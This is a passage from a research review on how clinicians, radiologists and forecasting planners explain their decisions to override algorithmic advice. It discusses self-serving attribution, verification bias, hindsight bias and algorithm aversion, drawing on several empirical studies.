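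The sepsis model also sometimes made strange recommendations, such as 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". The doses were this small because of how the model's designers had simplified the data. They sorted past doses into five levels, and most patients received little fluid in a typical four-hour period, so even the higher levels were low by a clinician's standards. The clinician had noticed a real defect in the dose without knowing its cause. But the defect didn't show whether the patient needed fluid, which was what the study asked clinicians to decide.

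Twelve of the 24 clinicians fell into a group that Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiators", who accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the model, the negotiators took its advice on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both. The results of these partial overrides would be especially hard to explain. If a patient improves after receiving the fluids that the model recommended and the vasopressors that the doctor preferred, either treatment could be responsible.

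### "Back then the trends were different"

The practitioners who cite changes in the data are planners. Forecasters at one company that Fildes and Goodwin studied never gave their software more than three years of sales history because, they said, "back then the trends were different". Fildes and Goodwin found no evidence that anyone had tested this claim. Some forecasters used only the last six months of data.

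Acting on this belief can produce evidence that seems to support it. Statistical methods often need a long history to separate a pattern from noise, so software given only six months of sales data is likely to forecast badly. The planner then has a good reason to override it and may conclude that the market has become unpredictable. Limiting the data may also be unnecessary, since much business forecasting software already adapts to changes in trend. The planners were explaining how they set up the software, not a particular failed override, but a planner who already holds this belief can use it to explain any result.

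Radiologists would have had some reason for a similar worry. In the United States, a clinical AI tool cannot keep learning after regulators approve it unless the maker gets approval for a new version, so a change in patients or scanners could make it less accurate. But most of the complaints that Lebovitz and colleagues recorded were that the tools gave a result without showing what in the image had led to it.

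### "Maybe it's just me"

Experts who disagree with an algorithm sometimes blame themselves instead of defending their own skill. One of the radiologists who assessed bone age, whom Lebovitz and colleagues call Dr. D, said that she often disagreed with the tool and added, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages." A colleague wondered whether the algorithm was more accurate.

The doubts seldom affected the diagnosis, however. Dr. D estimated one boy's bone age at between eight and nine, while the tool's estimate was close to ten. She checked the X-ray and the textbook of standard images again, found nothing new in either and decided that the tool was overestimating. She could hardly have done otherwise, because the tool gave ages in years and months without showing which bones it had relied on, so she couldn't examine how it had reached its estimate. An observer would draw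 opposite conclusions about her capability belief from what she said about her own skill and from what she did with the recommendation.

Lung specialists had more information for judging the tool's advice. They could scroll through the scan around each spot the tool had marked, change the contrast and compare earlier scans, and they often changed their minds as a result. The tool found three nodules that one specialist had missed; he accepted two and rejected the third. Another rejected two marks after seeing that the tool had marked pieces of bone that can look like nodules. His explanation identified the cause of the tool's error, and a colleague could have checked it on the same scan.

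Breast specialists had less than three minutes per patient on average and tended to dismiss the tool's extra marks as "false positives" after a brief look. A mark is a false positive only if there is no cancer there, which nobody had yet confirmed. The specialists were relying on the same judgement that the tool had just contradicted. They may usually have been right, because most marks on a mammogram turn out to be harmless. But if they remember these marks as the tool's errors, their view of its performance will be based largely on their own opinions.

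Five intensive-care clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues judged a model that recommended treatments by whether it agreed with what they would do. They saw it as a summary of what less skilled clinicians did, although its designers had built it to favour treatments linked to survival. One participant said that seeing the model agree with their own decisions 95% of the time would convince them. That test counts every disagreement as the model's mistake and ignores patients' outcomes. Other participants asked for a randomised trial to see whether the advice improved care, which the model could pass while disagreeing with them.

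Almost nobody mentioned chance as a reason to reject a recommendation. In the sepsis study, only one clinician clearly referred to it. This clinician preferred to try fluids but was willing to follow the model because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". The clinicians had no results to explain, so one would expect them to say little about luck. The planners did have results, so their reluctance to call a random movement random is more informative.

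### When the rejected advice turned out to be right

None of these studies reports a practitioner explaining a rejected recommendation that later proved correct. The nearest case comes from the breast-imaging department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed. A radiologist had asked a patient to come back for more images because of a worrying area on a mammogram that the AI tool had not marked. A week later another radiologist, Dr. L, reviewed the case, looked up the tool's original result and exclaimed that it "didn't even mark the lesion that caught the radiologist's attention!" After studying the new images, she recorded that the area was benign.

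The tool marks areas it classifies as malignant. If this area was benign, the tool was right to leave it unmarked, and Dr. L had treated a correct result as a failure. But the case does not show how a practitioner explains the outcome of advice she rejected. A colleague made the first decision, so Dr. L was not explaining her own override. She also criticised the tool before she reached her verdict on the new images, and Lebovitz and colleagues do not report what she thought of it afterwards. They note that nobody can be sure the area was benign without following the patient's health for longer.

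This case was not unusual. Radiologists often asked for more images and then decided that nothing was wrong. These outcomes don't show that the tool was good, because most suspicious areas turn out to be benign, and a tool that never marked anything would also be "right" in most of these cases. To judge the tool, the radiologists would have to compare the unmarked areas with the marked ones.

Because of verification bias, practitioners are unlikely to learn that a recommendation they rejected was right, so they have little chance to explain it. When the tool marks an area that the radiologist considers normal, the patient usually goes home without further testing. Lebovitz and colleagues found this kind of disagreement far more common than cases where the radiologist worried about an area the tool had not marked. Many radiologists may therefore never have known that they had rejected a correct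 recommendation, which helps to explain why a study of 40 radiologists over ten months contains so little about such cases.

### What political experts said

The best-known catalogue of explanations for failed predictions comes from politics. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and later asked them about the ones that had failed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he calls their explanations belief-system defences. Some experts said that an outside shock had upset a sound analysis, or that the conditions attached to their forecast had never arisen. Some said they had been wrong only about the timing. Others blamed bad luck, or said politics was too unpredictable for one result to mean much. Others said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was safer than underestimating it.

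Another common defence was that the prediction had nearly come true. People who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

Several of these arguments have obvious counterparts among people who override algorithms. An outside shock is a special case. A planner who says that a promotion worked, but later than planned, is using the defence about timing. A radiologist who orders a scan that proves unnecessary can fairly say that it was the right mistake. The near miss is harder to match because people who use it don't name a cause, but ask the listener to count a wrong forecast as nearly right.

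Any one of these defences may be true. The Quebec vote really was close, and a forecaster who had given secession a 45% chance would have made a reasonable forecast. Tetlock's evidence of bias is that experts were more willing to accept that history had nearly gone another way when this excused a failed forecast than when it threatened a theory they liked. His 1998 paper on the subject is subtitled *I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right*. A planner who discards only the cases where the software did better is being selective in a similar way.

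Tetlock's experts, however, were defending their own forecasts, not overrides of an algorithm. A political expert who is wrong has to explain only that error, but a planner whose override fails while the software's forecast comes close also has to explain why the software did better. "I was nearly right" explains only the planner's own error. The planner can also say that the software was right by luck or for the wrong reasons, an excuse that a lone forecaster does not need. Tetlock's catalogue is therefore a good source of explanations to listen for after an override, but it cannot show which of them people would use or what they would say about the algorithm.

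### How far to trust what people say

Interviews can uncover explanations that a researcher would not have thought of, but they are a poor way to find out how common those explanations are. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) recruited the 11 clinicians in the Netherlands whom they interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* through networking and word of mouth, and they warn that people with strong opinions about AI may have been the most likely to agree to an interview. Their participants also said that they had very little AI in their daily work, so they had few actual recommendations to accept or reject. The sepsis and hotline studies involved real tools but only 24 and 13 people, each group from a single organisation. Eleven of the 24 people in the sepsis study mentioned bedside information, which shows that the idea comes readily to mind but not that it accounts for 46% of clinicians' rejections.

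People can also be wrong about their own behaviour. One hotline screener said the tool had never led them to change a recommendation, but the researchers then watched the screener change one from "do not investigate" to "investigate" after seeing a high score. Staff had reason to follow the tool even when they did not believe it. They knew analysts tracked how often they overrode the highest scores, and some admitted going along with a score against their own judgement. Overrides also required a written explanation, which several considered a waste of time because nobody seemed to use it, or because the reply only told them why the score was right. Under these conditions, neither accepting a score nor giving a written reason for overriding one reliably shows what someone thinks of the algorithm.

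The reason someone gives for an override may not be what prompted it, even if they sincerely believe it. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that managers adjust more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting than those that come up late, when everyone is tired. This is only an anecdote, but if it is true, some products had their forecasts changed because of their place on the agenda, and no manager would have given that as the reason.

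A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Fildes and Goodwin repeat a story about a Nobel laureate who published a hypothesis to explain an oddity in an economic graph. The oddity later turned out to be an arithmetical error. Similarly, an interviewer who hears a planner explain a dip in sales cannot tell whether the dip had a cause.

Knowing a result can also change what people remember. In an experiment published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterward, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a doctor who overrode an algorithm might remember having doubts if the algorithm turned out to be right, or being sure if it turned out to be wrong. Studies that ask people to think aloud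 avoid this problem because there is no result to distort memory, but this also means they cannot capture how people explain a result.

A practitioner who tells an interviewer "I knew something the tool didn't" may be telling the truth. The hotline staff knew that the father was in jail, which was information the tool did not have. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, argue that clinicians can learn things from talking to a patient that do not fit the categories an AI system can process. Their article is philosophical and uses an invented case, so it shows that this is possible but not how often it happens. In the case, a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of internal bleeding and kidney disease. The AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to give no treatment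 and watch the patient closely, partly because the patient is stable and has had bad experiences with these drugs.

Pozzi and colleagues add that the doctor and the system may both be wrong, or each partly right. If the patient recovers without the drug, the doctor can truthfully say that the override worked and was based on something the patient had said. But the patient might have recovered just as well on the full dose, in which case the recommendation was still good, even though the doctor's private information was real.

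## Does protecting one's self-image shape the explanation?

A doctor whose patient recovers without the recommended drug can conclude that she judged well, or that the patient would have recovered either way. The first conclusion is more flattering, and psychologists have long suspected that people favour such conclusions for that reason. There is good evidence that people explain their successes and failures differently, but it is harder to show that they do so to protect their self-image. Most of the evidence also comes from exams, sport and laboratory games rather than from decisions to override an algorithm.

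### When people take credit and pass on blame

Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), in *When people are defeated by artificial intelligence in a competition task*, review research that found the self-serving bias in classrooms, businesses, sport and other competitions. The bias tends to appear when a task matters to the person doing it. They cite a 1999 meta-analysis by Campbell and Sedikides for the view that the bias protects self-esteem from threats, such as evidence that people are less able than they had thought.

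The bias also varies between cultures. A 2004 meta-analysis by Mezulis and colleagues, described by Yokoi and Nakayachi, found it more often in Western countries than in Asia. Japanese participants tended to do the opposite, crediting luck or the situation for their successes and blaming their own ability and effort for their failures. One proposed reason is that they want others to think well of them. If so, modest explanations may also protect their image.

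In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar list further conditions that earlier writers thought would strengthen the bias: other people are watching, the person was free to choose, and the person's ego is involved. An override often meets all three. When the planner raised the forecast from 600 to 650, colleagues could see both numbers, the planner was free to keep the original, and the planner's job was to know when to correct the software. On this reasoning, people should often give self-serving explanations when their overrides fail.

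But people also become more modest when they expect to face a similar task again. *Attributing the causes of group performance* explains this by the risk of embarrassment, since a later failure could refute a claim to high ability. A planner who must forecast the same product next month has reason to be careful about claiming a special feel for the market. The doctor who decides against a biopsy may never face such a test. If the embarrassment account is right, people will make their boldest claims about overrides whose outcomes are hardest to check. We still wouldn't know what they believe privately, because the planner may believe in that special feel without claiming it.

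### The case against a motive

In 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross objected that none of this requires a wish to protect the self. People usually try to succeed and expect to, so they take credit for a success because it fits what they were doing, while a failure surprises them and seems to need an outside cause. Surprise also led the planner in the earlier example to blame chance more often for defeats, but it came from a low opinion of the software rather than, as in Miller and Ross's argument, a high opinion of oneself.

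An example with invented numbers shows how much that opinion can matter. Suppose again that half of all results are coin tosses and the planner cannot tell which. In the other half, the planner's judgement decides the result, and overrides actually succeed 60% of the time. A planner who knew this would estimate a 56% chance that a failure was bad luck and a 55% chance that a success was skill. A planner who wrongly believed the success rate was 90% would estimate 83% and 64%. Both planners apply Bayes' rule correctly, and the second looks vain only because they overestimate how often their judgement succeeds.

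*It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) presents a formal model of people who hold inaccurate beliefs about their own ability. Overconfident people in the model take too much credit for success and blame outside factors too much for failure. They become dissatisfied with their surroundings too easily, so they try others and revise their confidence over time as they do. Underconfident people may instead stay in a bad environment. If the model applies to overrides, an overconfident planner would keep blaming the software and asking for a replacement, and might eventually notice that the failures continued with each new package. An underconfident planner might follow poor software for years.

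Neither argument explains where the inflated belief came from. The planner may have arrived at 90% through honest error, or through years of preferring to think well of their own judgement. In the second case, that preference inflated the belief long before the override failed, and the explanation given afterwards would involve no further bias. To find self-protection in the explanation itself, an experimenter therefore has to know what the person expected beforehand.

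### Skill or luck in a game of moles

Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, used a tablet game that posed a problem close to the planner's. Players had 800 milliseconds to hit a cartoon mole after it popped out of a hole, and then learned whether the hit counted as a success. Success depended on how close the finger landed to the mole's centre during "skill" periods, but was unrelated to anything the player did during "random" periods. The periods lasted 28 hits on average and changed without warning. After each result, players said which kind of period they thought they were in and how confident they were.

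Because players differ in how well they aim, the researchers set each player's boundary for success in the skill periods at the median distance of that player's hits in a preliminary task. Success was then about equally common in skill periods (56%) and random ones (50%). The 66 players identified the kind of period correctly 65% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues excluded 15 players who did no better than guessing or never varied their confidence, and analysed the other 51.

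These players answered "skill" more often after a success than after a failure. A small difference would have been reasonable, because someone who ignored their aim but knew how often each kind of period produced a success would put the chance of a skill period at about 53% after a success and 47% after a failure. The players' mistakes had a clearer pattern. In skill periods they were wrong more often after failures, so they tended to deny responsibility for failures they had caused. In random periods they were wrong more often after successes, so they also tended to take credit for successes that were due to chance.

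To find out why, the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the answers. In the model, a player expects success if the hit lands within some distance of the centre and failure otherwise. The player counts any result that contradicts this expectation as evidence that the period is random. This evidence accumulates over successive hits, though older evidence fades, and the more there is, the more likely the player is to answer "random". The model allows two sources of bias. The player may overestimate the distance that earns a success, and so be surprised by deserved failures, or may treat successes and failures differently once the result is known.

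Okamoto and colleagues found two biases. On average, players expected to succeed within almost twice the true distance. They also treated successes and failures differently: they gave more weight to surprises that came with a success, and success itself made them more likely to answer "skill". The inflated distance mattered more. The researchers compared versions of the model by AIC, which balances fit against complexity and is lower for better models. The full model scored 463.9. Removing the inflated distance raised the score to 525.5, while making players treat successes and failures alike raised it to 483.3 or 502.0, depending on which part of the treatment the researchers equalised. In simulations with the true distance, the bias in explanations disappeared from random periods and nearly disappeared from skill periods.

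Okamoto and colleagues interpret the inflated distance as an inflated perception of one's own motor ability, which is already present when the player acts and so is not merely an excuse made up afterwards. They may be right, but the players could not see the boundary, so a player who sensed accurately where the finger landed but thought the boundary was more generous than it was would produce the same inflated distance. Either way, the main source of the bias is a mistaken expectation of success, as Miller and Ross proposed. The experiment did not vary how much a failure threatened the players' self-image, so it cannot show that they were protecting it.

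After a failure, players were more confident in their answers during random periods than during skill periods. Their confidence was especially poor at predicting whether they were right when the failure reflected their own aim. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that the bias made people overconfident in blaming outside causes, but not in crediting themselves. If the same is true of planners who override algorithmic advice, their certainty that a bad month was bad luck is weak evidence that it was.

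The players hit closer to the centre after a failure than after a success, even when they had attributed the result to randomness, so a person can blame luck for an error and still correct it. Okamoto and colleagues found no sign that this difference was strategic, because it appeared in both kinds of period.

### People who forget about luck

The forecasters Fildes and Goodwin observed seldom blamed luck for their failures, which is odd if people readily do so. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, found a more general reluctance to consider chance. They asked 1,387 people in China and the United States to judge how well various practices worked, in scenarios where the success rate of guessing is known. Someone who guesses the sex of an unborn baby, for example, will be right about half the time. Many participants underestimated how well a guesser would do.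 Even those who got the figure right often failed to use it as a baseline when they judged an expert's predictions.

The two findings are compatible. After every hit, players in the game had to choose skill or randomness as the explanation, so they could hardly overlook randomness. Hong and Henrich's participants had to think of the baseline and apply it themselves, and they were judging other people's predictions. Planners in a review meeting are in much the same position, since nobody is likely to ask whether a result was random.

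Neglecting chance is self-serving only when it is selective. If a planner and the software disagree 20 times and each is right ten times, a planner who ignores luck could take their own ten wins as proof of talent, but could just as easily take the software's ten as proof of its quality. To favour themselves, the planner would have to consider luck only when the software wins, much as Tetlock's political experts were selective about near misses.

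### Teammates, random numbers and robots

A person who overrides an algorithm and wants to feel competent can adjust their opinion of either their own performance or the algorithm's. In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) studied this motive using feedback that had more than one possible cause. In their theoretical model, an extra source of uncertainty gives people more freedom to reach a flattering conclusion. Participants in the main experiment received feedback that depended on both their own ability and a teammate's, and they revised their beliefs in a biased way. The bias disappeared in a follow-up experiment that replaced the teammate with a "random fundamental" (the journal abstract's term).

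King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), a press account of the research, reports that 426 students took a computerised quiz, heard how they and a partner had done as a pair, and then assessed themselves and the partner. When the partner was human, they gave good news more weight than bad news in judging both their own ability and their partner's. They became more confident in themselves and more hesitant to swap partners when given the chance, even though a new partner might have been better.

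So the students did not protect themselves by disparaging their teammates. *No one to blame* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2018), the abstract of an earlier talk, is subtitled "Biased belief updating without attribution". People can keep a high opinion of themselves by giving too little weight to a bad result, without deciding that anyone else caused it. A researcher who asks planners only whom or what they blame would miss this.

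Giving too little weight to bad news would have a different effect after an override. The students received feedback about the pair, so discounting bad news left them with a higher opinion of both partners. When a planner overrides the software, a bad result for the planner usually means the software's advice was better. A planner who discounts that result keeps a high opinion of themselves and a low opinion of the software. The bias that led students to overrate their teammates could therefore lead planners to underrate the software, though Coutts and colleagues did not test this.

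Unlike the abstract, the King's College London press account says the students in the follow-up experiment had a "virtual robot" for a partner, and in it Murad suggests that overconfidence is less of a problem when people work with a robot or an AI tool. The abstract does not support going that far, because a random quantity has no skill to misjudge, whereas people working with an algorithm have to judge how skilled it is. Coutts and colleagues report a validation experiment in which people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions. An algorithm falls somewhere between a human teammate and a random number, since no person chooses each recommendation but people designed the system, and some of them may be the planners' colleagues. The results do not show which of the two planners would treat it as.

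*When success doesn't stick*, a researcher's account of another experiment, describes how participants repeatedly estimated things such as an animal's weight and learned how they compared with a reference group. On some rounds, an icon warned that a computer agent might have altered the score, which a robot angel could raise and a robot devil could lower. Participants said whether they thought the agent had interfered, and then how well they expected to do next time.

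When participants blamed the agent for a score, they changed their expectations roughly half as much as when they thought the score was their own. This is direct evidence that an explanation affects learning, although the participants were learning about themselves. It also suggests that people can partly explain a result away. Under selective dismissal, giving half weight to each of the software's wins would be enough to stop a planner learning about software that wins two disagreements in three, because its wins and losses would then carry equal weight overall.

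Participants with higher self-esteem tended to take credit for good scores and blame the robot for bad ones, while those with lower self-esteem did not. They may have been defending a good opinion of themselves. But people with high self-esteem presumably also expect to do well, so a bad score would surprise them more, and that surprise could lead them to blame the robot. The researchers could not assign self-esteem at random, so the result fits both explanations.

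### Losing to a machine and working with one

Yokoi and Nakayachi studied how people explained losing a game to a computer. In their first experiment, 74 Japanese students each took turns with an opponent removing coloured sticks from a screen, and whoever took the last stick lost. The researchers told some students that they were playing an AI and others that they were playing a person on the far side of a curtain. All of them played the same program, which the researchers had set up to win. The students then rated how far their own ability, their own effort, the opponent's ability and luck each explained the defeat.

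In the first experiment, losing players blamed their own ability most, whether they thought the opponent was an AI or a person. A second experiment, in which 788 Japanese adults played a game about picking up coins, had the same result. In the third, 500 American adults blamed the opponent's ability most and their own second. None of the experiments found a significant difference in what players blamed after losing to an AI or a supposed human. In the second experiment, fewer people wanted a rematch against the AI (34%) than against a supposed human (42%), but the other two experiments did not find this difference.

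These players blamed themselves more than the facts justified and showed little self-protection. In the coin game, whoever moved first could always win by following a simple rule, and the researchers always gave the program the first move. The questionnaire's luck items included the order of play and the arrangement of the coins, so players could have given the true explanation, but they rated luck below their own ability as a cause.

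However, the sample may exaggerate how ready people are to blame themselves. The researchers excluded people who noticed that they were meant to lose, failed an attention check, worked out how to win or realised that their supposedly human opponent was a computer. That removed 477 of the 788 people in the second experiment and 375 of the 500 in the third. Some of those excluded had a correct outside explanation for their defeat. The game was also new to the players and unrelated to their work. An experienced planner who does worse than forecasting software has much more self-image to protect, and has also seen the software's answer and rejected it.

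Jia and colleagues had 31 American students hunt for hidden treasure with a phone app presented as an intelligent teammate. Each student then received a made-up ranking of either first or 68th out of 74. The ranking had no statistically significant overall effect on how much students attributed the result to themselves or to the app, though the winners' tendency to attribute it more to themselves came close to significance. Among the less sociable students, winners attributed the result more to themselves than losers did, but losers attributed it less to the app than winners did, which is the opposite of blaming the app.

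These results support only tentative conclusions because the study had just 31 participants and its questions were poorly worded. The researchers measured attribution to the app by asking whether it had "deliberately acted in the given way", but someone could think that an app sent them down the wrong street without thinking that it did so deliberately.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a situation closer to an override. It analysed 26 video-game players who commanded five aircraft in a naval battle. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. The players could follow or ignore either adviser. They made up to seven decisions per game and saw their score only at the end, so a bad score could have come from any one decision or from several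 together.

The advice was imperfect, and the timing of the defence affected the score most. The defence adviser favoured sending several defenders at once as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they sent them late and a few at a time. After a bad game, players often kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack, against the attack adviser's recommendation to attack early. The timing of the attack had a smaller effect on the score, and Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

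Parakh and Feigh infer this from what players did in the next game. They also asked players whether each adviser had given them bad suggestions, but did not analyse the answers. A player who attacked later might have blamed the attack adviser, or might have wanted to keep some aircraft in reserve. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players held aircraft back because they associated losing with too little defence, an explanation that does not involve pride. They also acknowledge that their standard for a correct response came from running the AI advisers without a human, which produced situations that some players never faced.

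According to their summary of earlier research, people who used everyday AI systems tended to share responsibility for good outcomes with the system. For bad outcomes, they tended to hold one party responsible, sometimes the AI and sometimes themselves.

### An experiment that could detect self-protection

To show that people protect their self-image when they explain an override, an experiment would need to have participants override a real recommendation and explain the result, while randomly varying how much a failure threatened their view of themselves. The players in Parakh and Feigh's experiment could override recommendations, but the researchers did not analyse their explanations. The mole players and the students with the robot angel explained their results but had no recommendation to reject. None of these experiments varied the threat to self-image.

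Studies need to measure professionals' resistance to AI, their explanations of its results and their behaviour separately. Evidence that professionals feel threatened by AI would not show whether the threat shapes their explanations if it measured only resistance. A radiologist who fears that a tool will devalue her training may argue against buying it, but still say it is good at finding tumours when it finds one she missed. Another may welcome the tool but dismiss each of its successes as luck. Dr. D wondered aloud whether she could read bone ages at all, but still kept to her own estimate.

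Suppose a researcher recruits experienced demand planners and tells half of them that the task measures the central skill of their profession, and the other half that it is a trial of a new screen layout. All the planners see the same sales histories and software forecasts, make a final forecast for real money, and state the probability that their figure will be closer than the software's. They then learn what sales were. The researcher can compare planners who had the same expectations and received the same result, which deals with Miller and Ross's objection.

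After learning the result, the planners rate each possible cause separately, because the label "external" would cover both the software's quality and chance. If planners protect their self-image, those who think their professional skill is at stake should respond differently from the other planners. When the software does better, they should give more weight to chance, special circumstances or a changed market, and less to the software's quality. When they do better themselves, they should give less weight to chance. If the two groups give the same explanations, the bias probably comes from expectations or some other error that does not depend on a threat to self-image, or else the instructions were too weak to create one.

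A remaining difficulty is that planners who feel threatened might override more often, or on different products, so the researcher would be comparing explanations for different decisions. A partial solution is to include some real past cases in which the software's forecast looked so strange that almost any planner would reject it, with some forecasts that proved right and some that proved wrong. Nearly everyone in both groups would then have the same overrides to explain.

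## Do people revise their view of the algorithm after the results come in?

Company records seldom include a planner's explanation of a failed override, but they include the planner's next forecast. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin (2016) used such records in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* to study what forecasters do after an adjustment makes a forecast much less accurate. They got the idea partly from research showing that poker players play less cautiously after losing a large sum on a single hand.

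### What counts as a big loss

Petropoulos and colleagues compare the change the forecaster made with the change that would have been exactly right:

β = (expert forecast − statistical forecast) / (actual sales − statistical forecast)

The statistical forecast comes from the software, and the expert forecast is the figure after the planner overrides it. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, the planner raises this to 130, and sales are 90. The planner added 30 but should ideally have subtracted 10, so β = 30 / (−10) = −3.

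A β of 1 means the adjustment was perfect. Between 0 and 1, the planner moved the forecast the right way but not far enough. Between 1 and 2, the planner went too far but still improved the forecast. Below 0 or above 2, the software's figure was closer. The researchers call it a "big loss" if β is below −1 or above 3, which means the planner's error was more than twice the software's. In the example, the planner missed by 40 and the software by 10. The planner who raised 600 to 650 and then saw sales of 580 also had a big loss, with a β of −2.5.

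The measure picks out months in which the software did much better than the planner, but not all of those months would have felt like failures. If the software forecasts 100, the planner changes this to 104 and sales are 101, β is 4, but the planner missed by only three units and may feel that both forecasts did well.

### What forecasters did next

The data came from a multinational company and covered monthly sales of 774 pharmaceutical products between October 2004 and October 2006. They included 18,192 adjustments, about a quarter of which ended in a big loss. In an earlier survey, the company's forecasters had said they reviewed their past performance when making new forecasts, so they probably saw many of these results.

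Petropoulos and colleagues expected forecasters to overreact to a big loss by making their next adjustment larger than usual and in the direction of the last error. For example, a planner who had forecast 130 and sold 90 would now lower the software's forecast. The researchers also expected this overreaction to often cause another big loss. The percentages below come from the counts and the fitted equation in their paper. A "very large" adjustment is in the top quarter of all adjustments, after allowing for how much each product's forecasts vary.

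| What the forecaster did in the next month | After a big loss | After any other adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Made a very large adjustment | 30% | 23% |
| Adjusted in the direction of the last error (small adjustments) | about 30% | about 50% |
| Had another big loss | 33% | 23% |

After a big loss, forecasters made larger adjustments and tended to have another big loss, but they were less likely than usual to reverse direction. A planner who had raised a forecast too far usually raised the next one as well. After 13% of big losses, forecasters made a very large adjustment that went against the last error and produced another big loss, compared with after 5% of other adjustments. Forecasts adjusted after a big loss were on average 14% less accurate than the software's.

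Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that the forecasters seemed to ignore the feedback instead of overreacting to it. The figures for direction are close to what one would expect if results had no influence. Following the error always means reversing the direction of the previous adjustment after a big loss, and repeating it after an adjustment that was too small. A forecaster who repeated the direction of the last adjustment 70% of the time, whatever the result, would therefore follow the error 30% of the time after a big loss. The same forecaster would follow the error about 49% of the time after the other adjustments, because about half of those went the right way but not far enough. Both figures nearly match the table.

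Habit might also explain the other two rows. A manager who always makes large adjustments will have more big losses than a cautious colleague, and will also make more large adjustments in the following months. The tests behind those rows pool all managers and products, so they cannot separate a reaction to a loss from a difference between people. Petropoulos and colleagues also left out the 384 cases in which the forecaster accepted the software's figure. These were only 2% of the total, but a forecaster who had concluded that the software was better might accept its figure.

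### Why the next forecast doesn't reveal the explanation

Petropoulos and colleagues found evidence against three possible reasons for persisting after a big loss. Forecasters might have raised forecasts on purpose because running out of a drug costs more than holding too much of it. But 42% of adjustments were downward, and people behaved similarly after upward and downward adjustments that had gone wrong. Forecasters might also have committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance results soon balance out. The software's errors just before each big loss would then have been unusually large, but they were slightly smaller than average. Or forecasters might have expected a special event that arrived late. The software would then have made a large error when the event came, but after two big losses in a row its errors were again smaller than average.

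That left the possibility that forecasters were making bold changes based on unreliable or misread information. However, the test for late events checks whether the events happened, not whether forecasters expected them. If a planner waits for a promotion that never takes effect, the software's forecast will be accurate throughout, even though the planner sincerely thinks the promotion is late.

Suppose the planner who forecast 130 and sold 90 gets another software forecast of 100 and again raises it to 130. The planner may be blaming bad luck, a late promotion or the sales team. Or the planner may respect the software but have a manager who insists on 130. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that some forecasters may have attributed the loss to a temporary shock.

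If the planner leaves the 100 unchanged, the reason is just as uncertain. The planner may have gained respect for the software or only lost confidence in their own judgement, or the event that prompted the override may be over. The study measured forecasters' behaviour, and the researchers would have had to ask them to find out what they believed.

### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave the best-known evidence that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person after seeing each make mistakes. In their first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

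Some participants made 15 practice predictions and saw the model's prediction and the correct answer after each one. Others saw only the model's results, only their own, or none. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten further students. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task in which people made nearly twice as much error as the model.

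Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of results saw the model do better overall. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered average confidence in it from about 3.1 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

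But seeing the model make mistakes partly corrected participants' overestimates of its accuracy. Those who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth for 47% of students. Those who had seen both sets of results guessed 37%, and those who had seen only the model's guessed 28%. The true figure, judging by the pay the model would have earned, was about 18%.

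People who had seen both sets of results guessed that their own predictions would come within five percentiles of the actual outcome 32% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%. On average, they still correctly believed that the model was more accurate than they were. Yet across the studies, participants who had seen the model's results usually bet on the human, as did most people who were equally confident in both. A supervisor could therefore learn from outcomes that an algorithm is better and still keep overriding it.

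Dietvorst and colleagues asked about confidence and beliefs only after participants had chosen, so the study cannot show exactly how belief affects choice. Someone who had just bet on their own predictions might have lowered their opinion of the model to justify the bet.

An exploratory result from Dietvorst and colleagues was that participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This bears on Weiner's distinction between lasting and passing causes. If people expect their own errors to fade and the model's to continue, the same mistake will lower their expectations of the model more than their expectations of themselves. But the researchers measured these general opinions, not how participants explained any particular error.

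These participants saw the results of many cases in which they and the model disagreed, but none in which they had overridden it. During practice, they made their own prediction before seeing the model's, which they could not use. Those who then chose to rely on themselves for the ten paid predictions did reject the model, but they got no feedback on those predictions, so they never learned whether rejecting it had been a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants why they had made their choice, but the article does not analyse the answers. In any case, the answers would be reasons for rejecting the model, not explanations of what happened afterwards.

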